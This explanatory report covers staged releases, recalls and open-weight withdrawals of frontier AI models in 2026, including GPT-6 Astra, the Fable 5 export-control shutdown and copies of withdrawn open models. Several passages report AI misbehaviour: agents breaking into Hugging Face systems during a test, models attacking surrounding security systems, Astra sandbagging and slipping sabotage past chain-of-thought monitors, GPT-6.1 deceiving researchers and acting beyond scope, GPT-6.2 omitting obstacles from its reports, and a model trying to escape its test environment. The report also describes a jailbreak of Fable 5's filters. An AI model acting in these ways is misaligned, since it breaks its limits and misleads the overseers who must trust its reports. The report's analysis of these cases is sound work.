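The launch partners were all based in the United States and were among the largest producers of the software that other firms rely on. Choosing them was a reasonable way to protect many people quickly, but it also gave a security advantage to companies that were already ahead. Chinese firms had domestic models, but the strongest of these scored 21.4 on a US government test of exploit writing, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a private company.

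Anthropic also gained evidence about how large organisations use the model, and a group of customers ready to pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. OpenAI had similar interests in its own programme. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales to cyber-defenders as a critical revenue stream. A company in this position has a commercial reason to widen access, regardless of what a stage reveals about safety.

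A government can also ask for a staged release. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). That month President Trump had also signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The scheme gives officials time to run their own tests, but it doesn't commit anyone to saying which test results would stop a wider release.

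### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held back its next major model, Astra, before anyone outside the company had ordinary access to it. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model is at that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

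OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also set up monitors for all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors check the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes while working) and alert staff who can interrupt the model.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical designation, the first for any of its models, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. If ExploitBench scores from different testers are roughly comparable, Anthropic's head start over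 OpenAI had lasted about five months.

Part of the delay came from an accident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept some larger runs on hold until August 28. It also built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

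OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity skills. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, and planned to loosen them as it learned. Starting with too many false alarms is sensible if loosening a filter is easier than dealing with a successful attack.

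However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past them. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if monitors miss more, it is less likely that anyone will learn in time that a release should stop.

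OpenAI soon expanded both who could use Astra and what it could do. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. An agent that works continuously has more chances to do something irreversible than a chatbot that waits for questions.

### A release that stopped, and one that followed

By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers, and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling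 users what work it had done. Customers had never had GPT-6.1, so they did not lose anything they relied on.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and had only recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access.

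GPT-6.2 may share one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is close to the complaint about how GPT-6.1 reported back to users. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 could still be much better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results in pre-release tests less reassuring.

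### Did the stages work?

In two cases, a stage clearly produced information that affected the next one. The Cornell scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full GPT-2, and the large number of flaws found through Project Glasswing led Anthropic to put more of its effort into patching. Both findings led to wider access or to more help for the people who had it. Releases were stopped or delayed instead by the internal tests of Astra and GPT-6.1, the Hugging Face accident, and government requests or orders.

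No developer in these releases chose to return to an earlier stage once outsiders had the model. OpenAI did pull back inside the company after the Hugging Face accident. It stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored a more limited way of running code and examined the remaining workloads one at a time. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI could withdraw access and restore it more slowly because the only users were its own staff.

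The lack of external retreats may mean that the outside stages went well, or that they were unlikely to find the most serious problems. Anthropic chose defenders as Glasswing's partners, so the partners could reveal a shortage of people to fix flaws but not how criminals would get around Fable 5's filters. In the terms of the pilot example, the detection probability *d* was high for the first problem and close to zero for the second.

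The stages were also short. Anthropic announced the second stage of Glasswing eight weeks after the first, and released Fable 5 a week after that. Mosk's study appeared in November, and even with six months of data he could not tell whether the programme had reduced attacks. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether to widen access long before anyone could know if the first stage had made software safer. Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within a year, so waiting for that evidence would have used up most of the head start. Astra's first stage was due to last only days, which is long enough to find a broken filter but not to see how people use the model once they are skilled with it.

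A developer could improve on this without waiting much longer. It could include skilled testers in the first group and pay them to attack the safeguards planned for the public version. It could also announce beforehand which results would make it pause the release or return to an earlier stage, so that outsiders could check whether it did. OpenAI's Critical threshold partly does this, because it is public and triggered stronger safeguards and a delay. But it is based on what a model can do before release, and a model that has crossed it can still be sold. A threshold for a release stage would have to be based on what happens during that stage, such as the number of users who get past the filters in the first month.

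## Recalling a hosted model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Within three days of Claude Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got past one of its filters. Nobody had announced beforehand how serious a bypass would have to be for Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company and the US government argued about it for most of a day, the government imposed restrictions that evening, and customers lost access to the model for 19 days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

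### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026), customers could use it that day through the company's own service and through cloud platforms, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the less filtered version, only to partners in Project Glasswing.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days from unnamed sources on both sides. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, June 12, officials spent hours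 asking Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, they called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic left the models running.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even an employee working in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic announced the same evening that it would have to disable both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models kept running.

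The models came back in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter obtained by the Washington Examiner (*US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). The partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 with a new filter that passed more cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8.

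### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic and the administration agree that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered and who was being unreasonable.

The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. Sacks also denied that the controls were linked to Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

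Semafor's sources said, as Nolan relates, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which may also explain the haste. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

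Anthropic said on June 12 that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor, known flaws. On June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

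The public evidence about what Amazon's technique revealed favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. Officials may also have been worried that a better attack on Fable 5's filters might reach abilities that weaker models don't have, which would make a gap in its filters more serious than the same gap in a weaker model's. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos.

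Anthropic replies to this concern that it built the filters with a "safety margin". The filters block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and many that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets a few of the probably harmless requests through, which is what Anthropic thinks happened here. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30, but Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Developers and officials will then need a way to judge which jailbreaks justify a recall.

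After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. But asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws takes little skill, so the technique might score high on the last two. The draft does not explain how to weigh the four measures against each other. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" at once, but it doesn't say when it would withdraw a model.

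### Why one evening was enough

Anthropic shut off both models less than five hours after the directive arrived. It could do this because the models ran only on servers operated by a few companies. Once those servers stopped accepting requests, Fable 5 was unavailable everywhere.

The older model, Opus 4.8, was less than three weeks old and still running, and it had been receiving Fable 5's blocked questions since Fable 5 launched. Customers could switch to it through the same service without rebuilding their software. If Anthropic had retired Opus 4.8 when it released Fable 5, the order would have been much more disruptive. A developer that wants the option of recalling a new model therefore has a reason to keep the previous one available for a while, despite the cost of running both.

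Because Anthropic hosted Fable 5 and still had the weights, it could also reverse the recall once officials agreed. That matters when the alarm may have been false, because the harm is then mostly limited to the weeks without the model and the lost trust. But the recall could not undo what people had done with Fable 5 in its first three days.

Anthropic trained the new filter to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so Opus 4.8 answered some requests from programmers who had regained access to Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

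### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues call their five kinds of response "deployment corrections" and expect developers to combine them depending on the danger. Anthropic and the government used several in June and July.

| Kind of correction | What a developer can do | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | The directive barred foreign nationals; on June 26 an approved list regained Mythos 5 |
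| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | After the return, some subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, then needed usage credits |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, stop customers retraining it, limit its autonomy | Anthropic added a stricter filter and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 |
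| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer a narrower model, limit its tools | No new restriction; Mythos 5 was already for defensive work only |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Anthropic removed both models from the market on June 12 |

The limit on subscribers' use may have had more to do with computing capacity and price than with safety. The shutdown was the mildest kind, since Anthropic destroyed nothing. The licence requirement also worked somewhat like a bar on returning the models to service, although the officials who reviewed the models belonged to the same government that had restricted them.

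The government had first asked for a shutdown, but when Anthropic left the models running, it ordered only a restriction on users. This still led to a shutdown, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and could be sure of excluding foreign nationals only by excluding everyone. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that paying customers are easier to identify than people who use another company's product built on the model, and that telling the latter apart may require identity checks and data-sharing rules. In one of their scenarios, approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, keep full access while the developer limits everyone else.

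Knowing who the customers are can help a developer restore a model sooner. Mythos 5 came back five days before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. One likely reason is that officials could approve its limited set of user organisations by name, while almost anyone could use Fable 5. But finer control over access has drawbacks. A developer that can exclude people by nationality has to collect more information about them, and a government may be more willing to order a cut-off that spares its own citizens.

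O'Brien and colleagues mostly imagined the developer making these decisions, with its security staff spotting a danger, correcting it and informing the authorities. They expected companies to hesitate and suggested that regulators might have to give them a reason to act. Anthropic did hesitate, though that does not show it was wrong to. It thought the finding was too minor to justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

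### What developers did without Fable 5

The suspension removed one model from all its users on the same day, whether or not they wanted to stop using it, while similar models stayed available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this as a natural experiment to test whether the stronger model had been helping programmers finish more work. The study looked at pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which is merged into the project if accepted. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can record which model helped with each pull request.

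Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. While the model was available, 82.3% of their pull requests named it. During the suspension 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after access returned, only 26.9% named Fable 5.

To see whether losing the model affected Fable 5 users' work, Hua compared the share of their pull requests merged within seven days with the share for 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Her method, difference-in-differences, measures how each developer's merge rate changed over time and subtracts any change in the control group on the same days. It assumes that, without the suspension, the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel. The Fable 5 users' merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had the model than when they did not, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to +4.3. The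 data are therefore compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain from having the model. Of Hua's many alternative calculations, only one produced a statistically significant gain, of 3.6 points. The Fable 5 users also opened about as many pull requests a day during the suspension (5.0) as before the release (4.8).

These results are only weak evidence that people can give up an AI model without much trouble. Hua's question was whether benchmark scores predict useful work, and the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to lose a skill or reorganise a team around it. The results don't show what would happen to someone who had depended on it for a year.

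They also had a close substitute in Opus 4.8, so they lost a better model for a while but never had to work without AI. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8, but the older model could probably do most of what these developers needed. In Anthropic's tests on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, one in five Fable 5 runs had fallen back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal.

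The merge rate was not a very sensitive measure either. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. A merge therefore mostly meant that the author was satisfied. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could have raised the rate by at most about 7 points. The rate would not change if Opus 4.8 produced slightly worse code that authors still accepted. Hua could also use only the pull requests whose descriptions named the model, which were about 1% of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code.

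Hua's figures cannot separate the possible reasons for the low return to Fable 5. Some developers may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. But the new filter was also sending some coding requests to Opus 4.8, subscribers faced new limits on Fable 5 and then extra charges, and Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended.

### Who can order a recall

Keeping the weights on central servers lets the developer recall a model, but it also lets anyone who can compel the developer force a recall. On June 12, one letter to an American company ended access for people in countries whose governments had no part in the decision.

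The legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department relied partly on a law that lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a rule that lets it tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. As Mayer Brown explains, that rule concerns particular countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. The department had also long held, in three published opinions, that using software remotely without receiving the underlying code or technology was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers.

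Few officials had to agree to the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

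A government that had to consult four departments might act too late to stop a real attack, but acting quickly makes mistakes more likely, and a private letter gives outsiders little to check. Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

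Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants a law setting out a transparent process based on technical facts. No such process existed in June. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts, and critics said the new controls amounted to licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after the controls ended, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

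### How allies reacted

The European Commission objected within two days. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). On June 15 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*).

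National politicians were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported these reactions, along with official EU estimates that over 80% of the bloc's technology, and 70% of its cloud computing, comes from outside it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models". In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, saw the shutdown as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

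Many security specialists also thought the order was counterproductive. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Some researchers wanted massive joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, The Decoder reported. Contracts might not help much against an order like the one in June, since Anthropic's customers had contracts too. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested smaller and more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race. The European Commission had already proposed a package on June 3 that aimed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven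 years. Critics of the package pointed out that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

In the short term, the EU sought more access to American models. On July 1, Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing, and that in the meantime it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Relying on two companies spreads the risk, but both are under the same government. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

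Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, accepted that the US might have had legitimate security reasons, but warned that acting alone could lead allies to reduce their dependence on American AI over time. If they do so by running open-weight models themselves, neither a government order nor a developer's recall could cut off their access.

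## Published weights that could not be taken back

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in one evening because only a few companies held copies of it. Microsoft has tried to withdraw two open-weight models and the AI company Runway one, but in the summer of 2026 people could still download all three from Hugging Face.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a Microsoft research group in Beijing published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The WizardLM team apologised on Hugging Face, saying it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that new models now had to pass. It promised to finish the test quickly and republish the model. An employee told the news site The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it could produce violent or disturbing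 content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

A few hours were enough for the model to spread. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them again to Hugging Face and GitHub. The user alpindale uploaded one copy on April 16, the day news of the withdrawal broke. More than two years later, in July 2026, the page for alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Some of those were probably automated, so the number of users may be much smaller.

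OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had rushed to host WizardLM-2 and began selling access at almost the moment Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI was still inviting people to try the model in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published the same week. If Microsoft's own test had gone badly, Microsoft could have kept its files offline, but OctoAI and everyone else with a copy could have kept running the model. The test could have prevented a bad release only if Microsoft had run it before releasing the model.

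### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway withdrew its model much later, removing the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, about two years after its 2022 release. The background, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, was a December 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory. The observatory had found links to child sexual abuse imagery in LAION, a huge index of online images used to train image generators. It also identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

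LAION took its dataset down immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw those "tainted models" from distribution. Days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still available, the company removed it. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained.

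An account called SD v1.5 community had posted a replacement by September 7, at most nine days after Runway's removal. By November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for it. Comfy-Org kept another copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, for people who need to test old models, and states that one of the files is identical to Runway's original. The removal did cause some inconvenience. A user called aki0327 got an error message from Runway's old page and asked for help on Hugging Face's forum, where another user replied with the location of a copy. At least one more mirror, described by flishh in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still up in August 2026.

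### VibeVoice

Microsoft published VibeVoice on August 25, 2025. The model could turn a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers, and could imitate a real person's voice from a recording. Eleven days later, Microsoft wrote in its notes to *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech-generating code. It did not describe those uses.

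Volunteers had copied the model before Microsoft published this explanation. According to vibevoice-community (2025), which maintains a substitute for Microsoft's code, Microsoft removed everything, volunteers made their backup on September 4, and Microsoft restored its page without the code the next day. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror of the whole model family, dates the removal to September 5, a day after the copy. In both accounts, a copy existed by September 4.

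Microsoft took down the largest version of the model, but its own copy of the weights for a smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was still on Hugging Face in August 2026. Volunteers supplied the missing code, so people could keep using both versions.

AEmotion Studio lists three safeguards that Microsoft had added: a spoken notice that AI generated the audio, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests to help spot abuse. It says all three are "baked into the released weights". That can't be true of the log, because weights are only numbers and can't keep records or send them to anyone. A safeguard that depends on software around the model lasts only as long as the person running the model keeps that software.

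### Why copies outlast a removal

People saved copies of WizardLM-2 within hours, and they had two years to copy Stable Diffusion 1.5 before Runway removed it. A withdrawal can also prompt more copying. Volunteers created the vibevoice-community version because Microsoft had removed the original, and said their purpose was to preserve it. Most people who keep these copies seem to have ordinary reasons, such as reproducing old results or keeping their software running.

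Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence and WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, and both licences let people copy, change and share the material. AEmotion Studio argues that the MIT licence still covers the weights Microsoft withdrew. The person who uploaded another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, takes a similar view of the licence and invites any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint.

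Hosting sites can also remove models, but users can move them elsewhere. After the image-model site Civitai came under pressure from payment processors and banned models designed to imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If every large host removed a model, it would be harder to find, but people could still share the files directly.

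Altered versions make a coordinated removal harder still. A host can automatically recognise an exact copy by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, but any change to a file changes its fingerprint. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, uploaded by the user cstr, offers compressed versions of the large VibeVoice model and had 1,890 downloads in one month in the spring of 2026. Compression cuts the file from about 18 gigabytes to 11 or less, so people can also run the model on cheaper computers. *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, by Bezzam, converts the same model to work with a popular software library, and vibevoice-community added tools for training it on new voices and languages. To remove every version, a host would have to look for altered versions of the model as well as exact copies.

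### What a publisher still controls

A publisher can still decide what it hosts and what it releases next. It can release corrected versions, but these help only the users who install them. In December 2025 Microsoft released a faster VibeVoice model with a fixed set of voices. AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft did not publish the component that would let users add new ones, so people could have the weights without being able to imitate a chosen person. Leaving out a dangerous component before release is much more effective than withdrawing a whole model afterwards, but it works only if the dangerous ability depends on a part that outsiders cannot easily rebuild.

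Publishers can also use copyright to try to get published weights removed. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Runway's Stable Diffusion model, which it called a leak of its intellectual property. The thread *Legal issue(s)* shows that Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, and that Stability AI then dropped the complaint. Publishers who use a permissive licence give up most of this power.

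A stricter licence can preserve some ability to recall a model after its weights are published. The French company Mistral AI published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may retrain it and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. This could matter a good deal because the model is so large. Mistral's examples all run it on eight specialised processors, so most people will probably use it through a hosting company. Mistral could make a recall clause a condition of those licences. Hosts that obey the law would then have to stop offering the model after a recall, and only people who run it on their own hardware, or use a host that ignores the licence, could continue using it.

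### The dispute over publishing

Supporters and critics of open weights largely agree on these facts. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said of a published model that "it’s impossible to contain access", as quoted in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a reason to keep weights private.

Stock regards it as a benefit that published weights can't be taken back. "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," he said. He told Journal du Net, in *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, that publishing the weights guarantees that nobody can ever cut off access, because it is much harder to cut off a model that people have copied all over the internet. European customers had a recent reason to care, since Fable 5 had been recalled four months earlier. Access can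 also end through routine product changes. An entry dated September 29 in Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) announced that the company would retire a hosted model for reading documents the next day. Customers could move to a newer version at the same price, but they could not keep using the old one.

Mistral also argues that defenders need models they control. Guillaume Lample, its chief science officer, said customers had complained that they had little or no access to closed models and so could not use them to defend themselves. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes the company as saying that defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which closed models' safety filters can block. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a hacking test, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. The comparison is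 weak evidence of which model is most capable, but it supports the complaint about filters. An attacker who downloads Large 4 also gets much of the same help as a defender.

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. OctoAI could publish toxicity results for WizardLM-2 before Microsoft's team had finished its own test. A developer that hosts its model can choose whether to give researchers access.

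The remaining argument is that publishing one more model adds little risk when similar ones are already public. This is true if the public models are equally good, since an attacker who has one gains nothing from another. The argument fits Mistral Large 4 fairly well for general use, because Mistral itself reports that open Chinese models score higher on a broad index of ability. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at the launch that the model was "above the Chinese models on certain aspects, including cyber". If he was right, the argument is weakest for cybersecurity, where publishing the model could do the most harm.

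Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose that ten publishers in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the best one already public. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model is about 63% more capable than the best one available at the start, and nobody can take back any of the releases.

### What withholding a model buys

The Singapore Consensus estimates that open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer that keeps a model's weights private therefore probably delays an open equivalent by some months rather than preventing it. Some developers may shorten that delay by training their own models on the closed model's outputs.

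The value of those months depends on what people do with them. Because fixing flaws was the bottleneck for Project Glasswing's partners, a 3-month delay would have helped them much less than a 12-month one. The lag exists because most frontier developers keep their weights private, and a single developer could end it in a day by publishing its best model.

Even a short delay in publishing weights can reveal some problems. Microsoft took no more than 11 days to discover that people were misusing VibeVoice. If it had offered the model only on its own servers for the first two weeks, it might have seen the same misuse while it could still switch the model off.

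### Previews before publication

Mistral tried a version of this with Large 4, which it opened to the public on its own servers on October 6, 2026, planning to publish the weights on October 27. Journal du Net reported that Mistral would monitor use and automatically block malicious requests, including those for cyberattacks. A separate private service would let security firms and government authorities test the model's hacking abilities more deeply. Cybernews reported in *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* that they would get a version with fewer restrictions. Stock also said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it.

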